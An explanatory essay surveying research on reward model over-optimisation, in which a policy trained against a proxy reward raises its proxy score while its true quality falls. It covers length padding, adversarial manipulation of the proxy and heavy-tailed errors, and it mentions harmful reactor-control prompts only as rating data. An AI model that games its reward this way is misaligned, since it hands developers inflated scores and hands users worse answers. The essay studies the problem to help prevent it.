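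They also trusted this result less than their others, because it had recurred in other environments but not under some other training settings. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives further reason for caution. It tested reference resets, which periodically make the current policy the new reference point for the penalty. Resets outperformed a penalty that weakened during training, which in turn did notably better than a fixed one. Allowing more steps between resets also raised the gold score achievable at a given KL distance. Changing how the penalty is applied could not raise that score if a penalty never did more than stop training early.

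### Comparing optimisation methods

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL distance than best-of-n to improve the gold score or to over-optimise. A developer who applied a safe limit of 6 nats from best-of-n experiments to reinforcement learning could stop training much too early.

Reinforcement learning and best-of-n look more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score, which both methods optimise. However, reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, though its gold score eventually peaked higher.

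### Training without a separate reward model

Direct alignment algorithms, the best known of which is direct preference optimisation (DPO), train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. They make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. Because there is no separate proxy to optimise against, it isn't obvious that the policy should over-optimise at all.

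Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that over-optimisation also occurs in direct alignment algorithms such as DPO. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using about 92,000 comparisons. They tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven penalty weights to vary how far the policy could move from its starting point. The gold score was how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

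As the KL distance increased, the win rate rose and then fell. Many runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The smallest model began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the largest was more robust and showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO. Correcting for length did not remove the problem, and a different model trained on a different dataset showed a similar pattern.

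This does not necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size hardly matters, because in a direct alignment algorithm the policy also serves as the reward model. Changes in the policy's probabilities act as the scores it learns from the comparisons. Enlarging the policy therefore enlarges the proxy too, and larger proxies were also more robust in the 2022 experiments.

The reinforcement learning formula, *d*(α − β log *d*), fitted the win rates well, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in KL distance. The best-of-n formula, which is quadratic in *d*, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a peak and the use of *d*, but aren't enough to determine which of the two formulas is right.

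Unlike in Gao and colleagues' protocol, the gold scorer here, GPT-4, only graded the results. People labelled the comparisons, so a falling win rate could partly reflect disagreement between GPT-4 and the labellers.

The same pattern has appeared with proxies that produce a written verdict instead of a number. In one run by Raychev and colleagues, the gold rating fell from 803 to 502 between training steps 320 and 460, while the proxy rating rose from 1,808 to 1,972.

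### Repeated rounds of labelling

Instead of stopping at the peak, a developer can collect new comparisons of the policy's latest responses, train a new proxy and continue. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict how much this would help. Suppose that *k* rounds cover a total distance *d*, each contributing *d*/*k*, and that α and β stay the same in every round. Adding up the gains gives

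$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta d\log k.$$

The last term, β*d* log *k*, is the benefit of relabelling. In the reinforcement learning illustration, with α = 1 and β = 0.4, one round gives a gain of 1.8 at *d* = 4.5. Over the same total distance, a second round would add 1.2, a third 0.7 and a fourth 0.5. The formula can't hold for every *k*, because it predicts unlimited improvement as rounds get shorter. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail below some minimum distance but didn't test it.

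In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, a 410-million-parameter policy and proxy reward models of 70 million or 160 million parameters. They added comparisons for 1,000 prompts in each round and repeated most experiments with eight random seeds.

Relabelling reduced over-optimisation. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below its starting value once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the original model. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at those distances when the researchers restarted the policy from the original model each round. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but most methods improved little after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

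How the researchers used the earlier rounds made a large difference. Training each new proxy on all the comparisons collected so far worked best, ahead of using only the newest ones or a fixed-size sample from every round. When the proxies had 70 million parameters, averaging the scores or parameters of proxies from different rounds was no better than using the latest proxy. With 160 million, averaging the scores helped more and came close to the results of training on all the comparisons.

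Pooling may help partly because it adds data. If each prompt supplied one comparison, the first proxy had 1,000 comparisons and the fourth had 4,000. Gao and colleagues' proxies learned almost nothing from fewer than 2,000. But more data can't be the whole explanation, because results also improved when the researchers kept the training set size constant.

Restarting from the original model was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation. When runs continued from the latest policy, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting partway between the old and new policies did better, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

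Wolf and colleagues did not fit the β*d* log *k* formula to their results, and their experiment departs from its assumptions. The formula assumes that each round continues from the last and covers only a short distance. Their most successful policies restarted from the beginning each round, so the distances did not add up. The policies that did continue had first trained for 6,000 steps, long enough to over-optimise. Pooling the comparisons probably changed α and β too. The diminishing returns they observed are consistent with a logarithm, but also with many other formulas. For a developer, the more useful lesson is that new labels collected after a policy has gone badly wrong may come too late unless training also restarts from an earlier model.

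### How much improvement a given number of labels allows

Gao and colleagues varied the number of labels and the KL distance separately. A theory published in September 2026 combines them. For *M* comparisons and a KL budget of *K* nats, it finds that the largest achievable gain in gold score grows in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}.$$

The smaller of *K* and log *M* limits how much the policy can improve. Once *K* exceeds roughly log *M*, moving further from the starting policy brings no more improvement, and only new labels can help.

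The theory treats the true scores of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The proof that the gain can't be larger has two parts, one for each limit.

The KL budget *K* limits how selective the policy can be. The starting policy's choices don't depend on the scores, so its average gain is zero and it rarely chooses a very good response. An optimised policy can choose such responses often only by shifting probability towards them, which increases its KL distance from the starting policy. A standard inequality from information theory limits the gain to *K*/*t* + *t*σ²/2 for any positive number *t*. This limit is tightest when *t* = √(2*K*)/σ, where it equals σ√(2*K*).

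*M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different responses. The labels give no information about any other response, so its expected reward is the average. The policy therefore can't do better than the best of those 2*M* responses, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log 2*M*). The full result also allows for some responses being unavailable when the policy selects one, which lowers the limit.

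With a KL budget of 8 nats, about that of best-of-8,000 sampling, the first limit is 4 standard deviations. The second limit, set by the number of labels, is about 3.8 with 600 comparisons, so the labels are the constraint. With 500 times as many comparisons (300,000), the second limit rises by less than 40%, to about 5.2, and the KL budget becomes the constraint.

A second proof shows that a policy can achieve gains of this order. It uses the comparisons to fully rank about √(2*M*) responses, then picks the highest-ranked one from a random subset small enough to stay within the KL budget.

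Plotted against *d*, the square root of *K*, the σ√(2*K*) limit is a straight line with slope √2 σ. The 2022 best-of-n formula starts with slope α and bends below a straight line, so it stays within the limit if α is at most √2 σ. The 2022 reinforcement learning formula exceeds the limit very close to *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite.

The accompanying experiment used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The researchers trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses each. They recorded each proxy's highest average gold score at any *n* and compared four formulas for how that score grew with *M*. The table shows how much of the variation each formula explained for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxies.

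| Peak gold score grows in proportion to | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| √log *M* | 99.2% |
| log *M* | 99.0% |
| √*M* | 80.3% |
| *M* | 57.1% |

The first two formulas are statistically indistinguishable here. For the larger proxies, √log *M* fitted significantly better than the alternatives. It still fitted well when about a third of the labels were wrong, although log *M* then fitted very slightly better for the smallest proxy. Replacing best-of-n with an idealised form of reinforcement learning, which reweighted the same 8,192 responses instead of training a policy, gave similar results.

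The good fit is somewhat surprising, because the theory's assumptions don't describe the experiment. In the theory, a comparison gives information only about the responses compared. The real proxies had to score new responses to new prompts, which requires generalising from the comparisons they were trained on. The theory also assumes that gold scores are normally distributed, but they weren't. For the four prompts examined closely, very bad responses were more common than very good ones. The evidence that improvement slows sharply as labels accumulate is therefore stronger than the evidence for the theory's explanation. The fits also test only the dependence on *M*, since the researchers chose the best *n* for each proxy.

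Because the fits use only each proxy's highest gold score, they can't show whether the gold score falls or levels off at larger *n*. The theoretical limit levels off. It assumes an ideal proxy, whose score for each response is exactly the average true score that the comparisons imply. For such a proxy, the expected proxy and gold scores of the chosen response are equal however hard the policy optimises, so over-optimisation can't occur. The falls in gold score that Gao and colleagues and Wolf and colleagues measured must therefore come from differences between trained proxies and this ideal.

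## Why does the gold score fall while the proxy score keeps rising?

If a proxy's errors are ordinary random noise, optimising harder widens the gap between the two scores, but the gold score keeps rising. The falls in gold score described above therefore need a more specific explanation than an imperfect proxy.

### Independent noise

The simplest model treats the proxy score *P* as the gold score *G* plus noise *Z*. Both *G* and *Z* are normally distributed, and the noise is independent of the gold score. Answer length would be noise of this kind if the proxy favoured long answers but long and short answers were equally good. Gao and colleagues show that a response with proxy score *p* then has an expected gold score of

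$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid P=p]=\mathbb{E}[G]+\big(p-\mathbb{E}[G]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

The fraction is the share of the variance in proxy scores that comes from real differences in quality. If *G* and *Z* both average zero and have equal variances, the fraction is one half, so a proxy gain of 2 points brings an expected gold gain of 1 point, and noise accounts for the other point. If the noise had three times the variance of the gold score, the fraction would be one quarter and the expected gold gain would be 0.5 points.

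The table applies this to best-of-n, with both variances equal to one.

| *n* | Proxy gain | Gold gain | Gold gain if the gold scorer chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

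The fraction stays positive however large the noise is, so the gold score can't fall. If the variances are equal, halving every proxy score would close the gap on average, and the halved proxy would behave like the ideal proxy in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026). That paper is the source of the theory about labels and KL budgets.

Letting the error depend on quality is not enough to produce a peak either. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) allows the gold score and the error to be correlated but keeps them jointly normal. The expected gold score is still a straight line in *p*, so it can't rise and then fall. Its slope is now (Var(*G*) + Cov(*G*, *Z*)) / Var(*P*), which is positive whenever gold scores vary more than errors do. The slope can be negative if errors vary more and bad responses tend to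 be overrated the most, but then the gold score falls from the start.

### Responses unlike the training data

According to Gao and colleagues, the gold score falls mostly because optimisation moves the policy towards responses unlike any in the proxy's training data, and the proxy can make large errors on such responses.

Suppose the training comparisons contain answers of 100 to 300 tokens, and each extra 100 tokens in that range adds one point of quality. A proxy that awards one point per 100 tokens matches the gold score on this data, so it gets every held-out comparison right. Beyond 300 tokens, answers become repetitive and lose half a point per extra 100 tokens. A policy that writes 600 tokens has a proxy score of 6 and a gold score of 1.5. At 900 tokens, the proxy score is 9 and the gold score is 0, lower than the gold score of 1 for a 100-token answer.

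*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) shows a similar failure in a learned reward. When the researchers froze the reward during training, the policy's answers drifted from the length of expert answers by an average of about 950 tokens for an adult audience and 990 for children. By the end, the frozen reward ranked a random expert answer above a random policy answer less than 10% of the time. Refitting the reward during training reduced the drift to about 170 and 130 tokens. These diagnostics don't measure quality, so they show that the proxy's ranking reversed but not how much worse the answers became.

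Removing length from the proxy also removes some real information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) summarises earlier work in which balancing the lengths in the training data made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer response.

Gao and colleagues use the name extremal Goodhart for failures outside the proxy's training range, and regressional Goodhart for the effect of noise. The names come from a 2018 taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, which has two other categories:

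- **Causal Goodhart** occurs when a feature accompanies quality without producing it. Informative answers tend to be long, so a proxy may learn to reward length. Choosing the longest of several answers may still favour informative ones, but a policy trained to write more can add words without adding information. Gao and colleagues expected the resulting curve to resemble the one for noise.
- **Adversarial Goodhart** occurs when a policy deliberately manipulates the proxy, for example by padding its answers because it has worked out that the proxy rewards length. Gao and colleagues expected none in their experiments.

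The gold score can also fall without any unfamiliar responses. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) studies small simulated environments with fixed proxy rewards and explains the fall geometrically. While a policy can move in any direction, pursuing a roughly correct proxy also raises the true reward. Once the policy reaches a limit, it can only move along that limit, which may mean trading true reward for proxy reward. For example, a policy might first make its answers both longer and more accurate. When it can't make them more accurate, it may be able to raise the proxy score only by replacing useful detail with padding. The true reward fell in 19.3% of the paper's experiments, but that share depends on how the researchers generated the environments and rewards, so it isn't an estimate for language models.

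### Rare but enormous errors

Independent errors can cause a decline if they are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider responses whose proxy scores exceed some threshold. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, the average gold score of these responses returns to its starting level as the threshold rises, because a very high proxy score usually reflects one enormous error and so is no evidence of quality. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, the average gold score grows without limit, because a very high proxy score usually reflects good quality as well as a lucky error.

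A rough imitation of a heavy tail shows the effect. Suppose a proxy matches the gold score except on answers of one unusual length, which make up 1 in 10,000. It gives those answers a random bonus of hundreds or thousands of points, regardless of quality. If gold scores are normal with variance one, best-of-10 raises the gold score by 1.5 points and best-of-1,000 raises it by 2.9. Best-of-10,000 raises it by only 1.4, and best-of-100,000 by almost nothing, because nearly every batch of 100,000 contains an answer with a faulty score.

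A KL penalty may not prevent this. Suppose the starting policy's average proxy score is zero and its chance of scoring above *t* is 1/*t*³. A new policy could score above 1,000 in 1% of its responses, which would raise its average to at least about 10. Those responses would be 10 million times more likely than before, but the policy would rarely give them, so the KL distance would be only 0.15 nats. Scoring above a million in one response per 100,000 would also raise the average to about 10, with a KL distance of only 0.0003 nats. If the starting policy's scores were instead normally distributed with variance one, an average of 10 would require at least 50 nats. Kwa and colleagues caution that their proof shows only that such policies exist, not that training will find them.

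*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes instead penalising Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large increases in probability. Under one common version (order 2), the two policies above would have divergences of 11.5 and 18.4 nats. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed proxies, Rényi penalties kept the proxy and gold scores better aligned than a KL penalty did.

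Heavy tails may not explain the observed declines. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 responses written by a language model, the larger model's scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring one in 1% of responses would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. They couldn't search every sequence, so rarer and larger errors may exist.

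Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality could not produce the decline seen in the 2022 experiments. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that error and quality depend on each other. They do in the answer-length example, where the extra tokens that inflate the proxy score also make the answer worse.

Dependence between error and quality can also make heavy-tailed errors more damaging. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimising is useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a strong case in which worse responses tend to have larger errors. As the proxy threshold rises, average quality falls towards its minimum, well below its starting level. Surprisingly, quality falls faster when the tail is lighter. Doubling the threshold cuts average quality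 to a quarter with one tail and to an eighth with a lighter one.

### Curve shapes under best-of-n

The shape of the best-of-n curve depends on how the average gold score changes from the responses the proxy ranks lowest to those it ranks highest. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* relates each of the four possible shapes to the trends at the two ends of this ranking.

| Gold score as the shortest answers get longer | Gold score as the longest answers get longer | Best-of-n curve as *n* increases |
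|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Steady improvement |
| Rises | Falls | Improvement, then decline |
| Falls | Rises | Decline, then improvement |
| Falls | Falls | Immediate decline |

If all of a policy's answers are too short, its gold score will rise steadily. If its longest answers are too long, the gold score will eventually fall. It may fall immediately, even if the shortest answers are too short, because best-of-n starts from the policy's typical answer, which may already be too long. The curve can have more turns if the gold score changes direction more than once as answers get longer.

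Errors in a small part of the proxy's ranking can be enough to lower the gold score. In one experiment, researchers made the proxy agree with the gold score except among the responses the proxy scored highest, where they reversed the relationship. If the reversal affects the top 5%, the selected response comes from that group 40% of the time at *n* = 10 and 92% of the time at *n* = 50. From about *n* = 50, a selection rule that didn't always take the top response achieved gold scores 10% higher than one that did.

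In reinforcement learning, the gold score can also stall. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that even a poor response with a middling proxy score can slow improvement. If that score is above the policy's current average, training may first move the policy towards the poor response.

### Weakening the KL penalty

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculate how much gold score a developer loses by training on a proxy instead of the gold score. They assume that training finds the best possible policy for a KL penalty of weight λ. This policy multiplies each response's starting probability by *e*^(score/λ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If the proxy overrates a response by *N* points, the response gets an extra factor of *e*^(*N*/λ) before rescaling, so the effect of a given error grows exponentially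 as the penalty weakens.

Suppose a policy gives three kinds of answer. Ordinary answers make up 90% and have proxy and gold scores of 0. Good answers make up 9.9% and score 1 on both. The remaining 0.1% are padded answers, with a proxy score of 2 and a gold score of −1.

| Penalty λ | Proxy score | Gold score | Share of padded answers | Gold score lost by using the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.6% | 0.01 |
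| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 3% | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.45 | 18% | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 1.56 | −0.19 | 59% | 1.14 |
| 0.1 | 2.00 | −0.99 | 99.6% | 1.99 |

The loss grows quickly at first but can't exceed 2 points, the difference between the best and worst answers. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove a general upper bound on the loss, but it soon becomes too loose to be useful. For scores between −1 and 1, a constant in the bound can reach 7.4 at λ = 1 and about 5 billion at λ = 0.1.

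If the error is independent of the gold score, the formula gives a loss of zero. This is consistent with the noise model because the formula compares training on the two scores at the same λ, rather than at the same KL distance. When the gold score and the error each have a variance of one, training on either score raises the gold score by 1/λ, but training on the proxy takes twice the KL distance.

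Averaging several proxies reduces errors that differ between them but leaves shared errors in place. If every proxy favours long answers, their average will too. The researchers didn't run experiments to test their results on over-optimisation. In their other experiments, reinforcement learning fell well short of the best possible policy, so the formula may not accurately predict the loss in real training.

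### Separating the causes

Gao and colleagues tentatively attributed the difference between the proxy's initial slope and the fitted coefficient α to regressional Goodhart, and the fitted coefficient β mostly to extremal Goodhart. A commenter on the forum post about the paper objected that there was no reason for the effects to separate so neatly. The first author, leogao, replied that some regressional Goodhart, the noise that meets the model's assumptions, could be separated cleanly, but agreed that "the rest is a bit blurry".

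The examples above support the objection. Independent but heavy-tailed noise can bend the curve downwards, which would affect β. A normally distributed error that depends on quality can change the slope without bending the curve, which would affect α. So the two coefficients can describe a curve well without identifying what caused its shape.

### What proxy scores leave unknown

The variance and tail of the proxy's error, and how that error relates to quality, determine the gold curve. Proxy scores alone can't reveal these properties. For example, if the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and is normal with variance 2, the gold score and the noise could each have variance 1, or the gold score could have variance 0.2 and the noise 1.8. The distribution of proxy scores would be the same, but a proxy gain of 2 would bring an average gold gain of 1 in the first case and 0.2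 in the second.

The tail of the proxy scores is slightly more informative. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed proxy probably has light-tailed errors, because heavy-tailed errors would have to be cancelled out by a heavy tail in the gold score. A heavy-tailed proxy is harder to interpret, since quality itself may be heavy-tailed, as profits from share trading are. Neither pattern shows whether the longest answers score highly because they are better or because the proxy overrates length. With a gold scorer, researchers can subtract the gold score from the proxy score for each response and examine the errors directly. They can't do this when their only standard is human ratings, which have unknown errors of their own.

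## Why can the gap not be read off when human preferences are the gold?

When people replace the gold reward model, researchers have two gaps to measure instead of one. The first is between the proxy score and the human rating, and the second, label error, is between that rating and intended quality. For any response,

$$\text{proxy}-\text{quality}=(\text{proxy}-\text{rating})+(\text{rating}-\text{quality}).$$

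Take the tax question again, and suppose for now that all three quantities share a ten-point scale.

| Answer | Proxy score | Human rating | Intended quality | Proxy minus rating | Rating minus quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, wrong box | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Short, right box | 4 | 5 | 9 | −1 | −4 |

Researchers can estimate the human rating more precisely by asking more people, but they can't learn from this whether the rating matches the intended quality, because the ratings would look the same if the long answer really deserved a 7.

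In the forum discussion of the 2022 experiments, leogao described three ways a reward model can fail as a proxy for what people want. The model is less reliable on responses unlike its training data, it captures that data imperfectly, and the data may not reflect what people want. The first two cause the gap between proxy and rating, and the third is label error. Experiments with a gold reward model leave out label error. According to the forum post, label error "plausibly contains a majority of the difficulty of outer alignment", the problem of giving an AI system a training objective that matches what people want.

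### The price of a human curve

The first gap can be measured in principle, but this requires many human comparisons. Each win rate takes about 2,400 comparisons for a 95% margin of error of 2 percentage points, in line with the earlier estimate. Curves for nine proxies, with 20 checkpoints each, would therefore take about 432,000.

In *AlpacaFarm*, a toolkit for simulating human feedback, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) report paying $242 for crowdworkers to compare one model's responses with a reference model's on 805 instructions, or about 30 cents per comparison. At that price, the nine curves would cost roughly $130,000.

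Even a 2-point margin of error may be too wide to detect over-optimisation. Suppose people prefer a policy's answers to the reference answers 58% of the time at the peak and 56% of the time later in training. Both figures have sampling error, so detecting the decline takes about 4,800 comparisons per checkpoint, which doubles the cost. It is cheaper to ask people to compare the two checkpoints' answers directly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the earlier checkpoint would win about 52% of the time, and 2,400 comparisons in total might be enough. But the researchers would first need to know which two checkpoints to compare.

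Careless labelling raises the price further. If a random quarter of labels are the wrong way round, a true lead of 2 points shrinks to 1, and detecting it takes four times as many comparisons. (A quarter is the share of simulated labels that Dubois and colleagues flipped to imitate people's inconsistency.)

A large AI company could afford all this. The more serious problem is that the money buys little judgement. At the study's median wage of $21 an hour, 30 cents pays for about 50 seconds of work. If each comparison needed half an hour from a specialist charging $100 an hour, the nine curves would cost $21.6 million. Researchers can therefore reduce sampling error cheaply by buying many quick ratings, but raters are most likely to miss a wrong box on a tax form when they rate quickly.

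### No common unit

Comparisons leave more freedom in the scores than a single shift up or down. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, notes that the shift can differ from prompt to prompt. If

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+f(x),$$

then *r* and *r′* predict exactly the same preferences, because people compare two responses to the same prompt and *f*(*x*) cancels. So even unlimited comparisons of this kind can't show whether people were more satisfied with their tax answers or their poems.

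This ambiguity is harmless for training, because both rewards lead to the same optimal policy under a KL penalty. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give a general test, under which such ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result in the intended use. Finding the best policy passes this test, but subtracting one score from another doesn't, because adding *f*(*x*) to only one of them changes the difference.

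Researchers can remove *f*(*x*) by subtracting the starting policy's average score from the optimised policy's, provided both answer the same prompts. The resulting gain has a fixed zero point, but its unit is still undetermined.

The Bradley-Terry model defines the unit of reward by assuming that a one-point advantage means a 73% chance of being preferred. Suppose the proxy scores every optimised answer 2 points above the starting policy's answer to the same prompt. Under the model, people should then prefer the optimised answer 88% of the time. If they actually prefer it 60% of the time, the human gain is about 0.4 points and the gap is 1.6. But if a random quarter of the labels were reversed, people's underlying preference was 70%, which corresponds to a gain of 0.85 points and a gap of 1.15. The same answers and ratings therefore give different gaps depending on how much noise is assumed.

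Over-optimisation is easier to detect than the size of the gap is to measure. If the win rate falls while the proxy score rises, people like the responses less, whatever units the two are measured in. This conclusion requires only that the raters, their instructions and the reference responses stay the same.

*Direct Preference Optimization* plots the true reward against KL distance for the task of writing positive film reviews, where a sentiment classifier defined that reward. No such function was available for summaries and dialogue, so the paper reports win rates instead, mostly with GPT-4 in place of human judges.

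### Unstable ratings

People, unlike a gold reward model, can score the same response differently each time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues looked for such inconsistencies in two datasets of human scores out of 100 (*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, 2026). One person rated the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a short greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

Ratings swung similarly on dangerous requests, which matter more than greetings. Three pairs of prompts in the study asked for the same harmful thing in different words. When the same person rated both prompts in a pair, the two harm ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

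Averaging over many people and occasions would remove such swings if they were random, but in the harm dataset they weren't entirely random. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A routine decision about which raters to keep can therefore change the gold standard. The consistent raters weren't necessarily right, though. People who rate almost everything as very harmful have little room to contradict themselves, which may explain part of the link between consistency and higher ratings.

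People's judgements are also least stable when two responses are close in quality, and a researcher looking for over-optimisation most needs those comparisons. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want language models to use memory, ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days. Their choices of "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on pairs where people had marked one response "much better". Successive checkpoints differ only slightly near the peak of a gold curve, so a researcher who discarded the slight preferences would have little data left to locate the peak.

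The first gap is still meaningful, because a researcher can define the gold score as the average rating from a specified population, with fixed instructions and a fixed time limit. Each rating is a noisy estimate of that average. However, the average may change if the researcher rewords the instructions or recruits raters from somewhere else.

### Whose preference?

Averaging also requires deciding what to do when people want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

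Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of value from reading about the grant and the other 20%, the poorer students, gain 10. The information is worth 1.2 points on average, but four out of five users vote against it. If the poorer students gained only 2 points, the average would be −0.4 but the votes would be the same, because a vote records which option a person prefers and not how much the difference matters to them. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

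They also prove that a standard reward model instead ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule, if every pair of responses is equally likely to appear in the training data. A response's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. This ranking matches the ranking by average value when people's differences behave like independent noise of the same kind for every response. The two rankings can differ when, as with the grant, a few people care much more than the rest.

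Borda count can even contradict the majority. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) constructs an example with three responses, where A is best and C is worst. The percentages below are for one version of this example.

| Comparison | Share preferring the first response |
|---|---|
| A against B | 60% |
| A against C | 60% |
| B against C | 88% |

The majority prefers the better response in every pair. Yet B's Borda count is 64% and A's is 60%, because B beats C so easily. A reward model trained on these votes therefore ranks B first. Win rates can produce the same error. With C as the reference response, a policy that always gives B has a win rate of 88%, while one that always gives A has a win rate of 60%, even though people prefer A to B in a direct comparison. Whether a policy appears to have improved can therefore depend on the reference response, even if the human votes contain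 no sampling error.

Real votes contain some of this inconsistency. Xing analysed about 15,000 votes on 32 models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. If a single score per model explained the votes, the Bradley-Terry log-odds around any loop of models would sum to zero. About 4.2% of the variation in the votes did not fit this pattern, compared with the 2.5% that sampling noise alone would produce on average. The excess is statistically significant but small, and a single score per model still predicts the votes almost as well as possible. The excess may come from pooling different people and prompts.

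How much value users can lose in the worst case when their preferences are pooled depends on the training method. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Yang, 2025) measures this loss as the ratio of the average value users could have received to the average they do receive. For RLHF and DPO, the worst-case ratio is at least about β, where β measures how sharply each person's choices respond to differences in value. This is true even without a limit on KL distance. With a limit, the ratio can grow exponentially with β or be unbounded. Nash learning, which uses the probabilities that one response beats another instead of a single score, keeps the ratio to about β/2, the lowest that any method can guarantee.

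Human preferences depend on the instructions labellers are given as well as on who the labellers are. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which labellers had judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a reward model trained on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 52% of the time. The figure was 4% for a model trained on the harmlessness labels and 25% for one trained on both. Human preferences therefore gave three different standards, and more labelling would not have shown which one to use.

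To address this, the researchers train reward models that predict a range of scores for each response. A wide range indicates that the labels conflict, and a cautious developer can then optimise the low end. With one version of this method, the 25% fell to 13%. Such a model can detect disagreement, but someone still has to decide whose preference, or which instruction, should count.

### Why more ratings do not reveal label error

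Suppose a developer has settled all these questions and has unlimited money for ratings. The second gap remains. Write each rating of a response as

$$h = q + b + \varepsilon,$$

where *q* is intended quality, *b* is the label error that raters share and ε is random noise that averages zero. The average of many ratings approaches *q* + *b*. For any other value *b′* of the shared error, a quality of *q* + *b* − *b′* fits the ratings equally well.

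In the tax example, the average ratings are 7 for the long answer and 5 for the short one. These averages are consistent with the long answer having a quality of 2 and a rating error of +5, and the short one having a quality of 9 and an error of −4. They are equally consistent with both errors being zero and the long answer being better. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the average is 0.2 points with 100 ratings and 0.02 with 10,000. Collecting more ratings makes the developer more certain that the long answer's average rating is 7, but doesn't help determine whether its quality is 7 or 2.

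The same argument applies to comparisons. In Xing's model, the log-odds that people choose one response over another are

$$\ell=\eta+\beta\,\Delta,$$

where Δ is the difference in quality that a fully attentive judge would see, β is now the amount of attention people pay to that difference, and η is a default tendency, such as a liking for long answers. Here are three explanations of the same vote on the tax answers, in which 60% of people choose the long one.

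| Explanation | Quality difference Δ | Attention β | Default η | Log-odds ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The long answer is slightly better, and people notice | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| The long answer is much better, but people barely notice | 4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| The short answer is better, but people favour length | −2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Xing proves that for any votes, any set of qualities and any levels of attention, some set of default tendencies makes the qualities and attention levels fit the votes. A larger reward model or a bigger sample can't settle which explanation is right, but an assumption can rule one out. If people had no default tendencies, the third explanation would be impossible, and the majority would at least be right about which answer is better, though the size of the difference would still be unknown.

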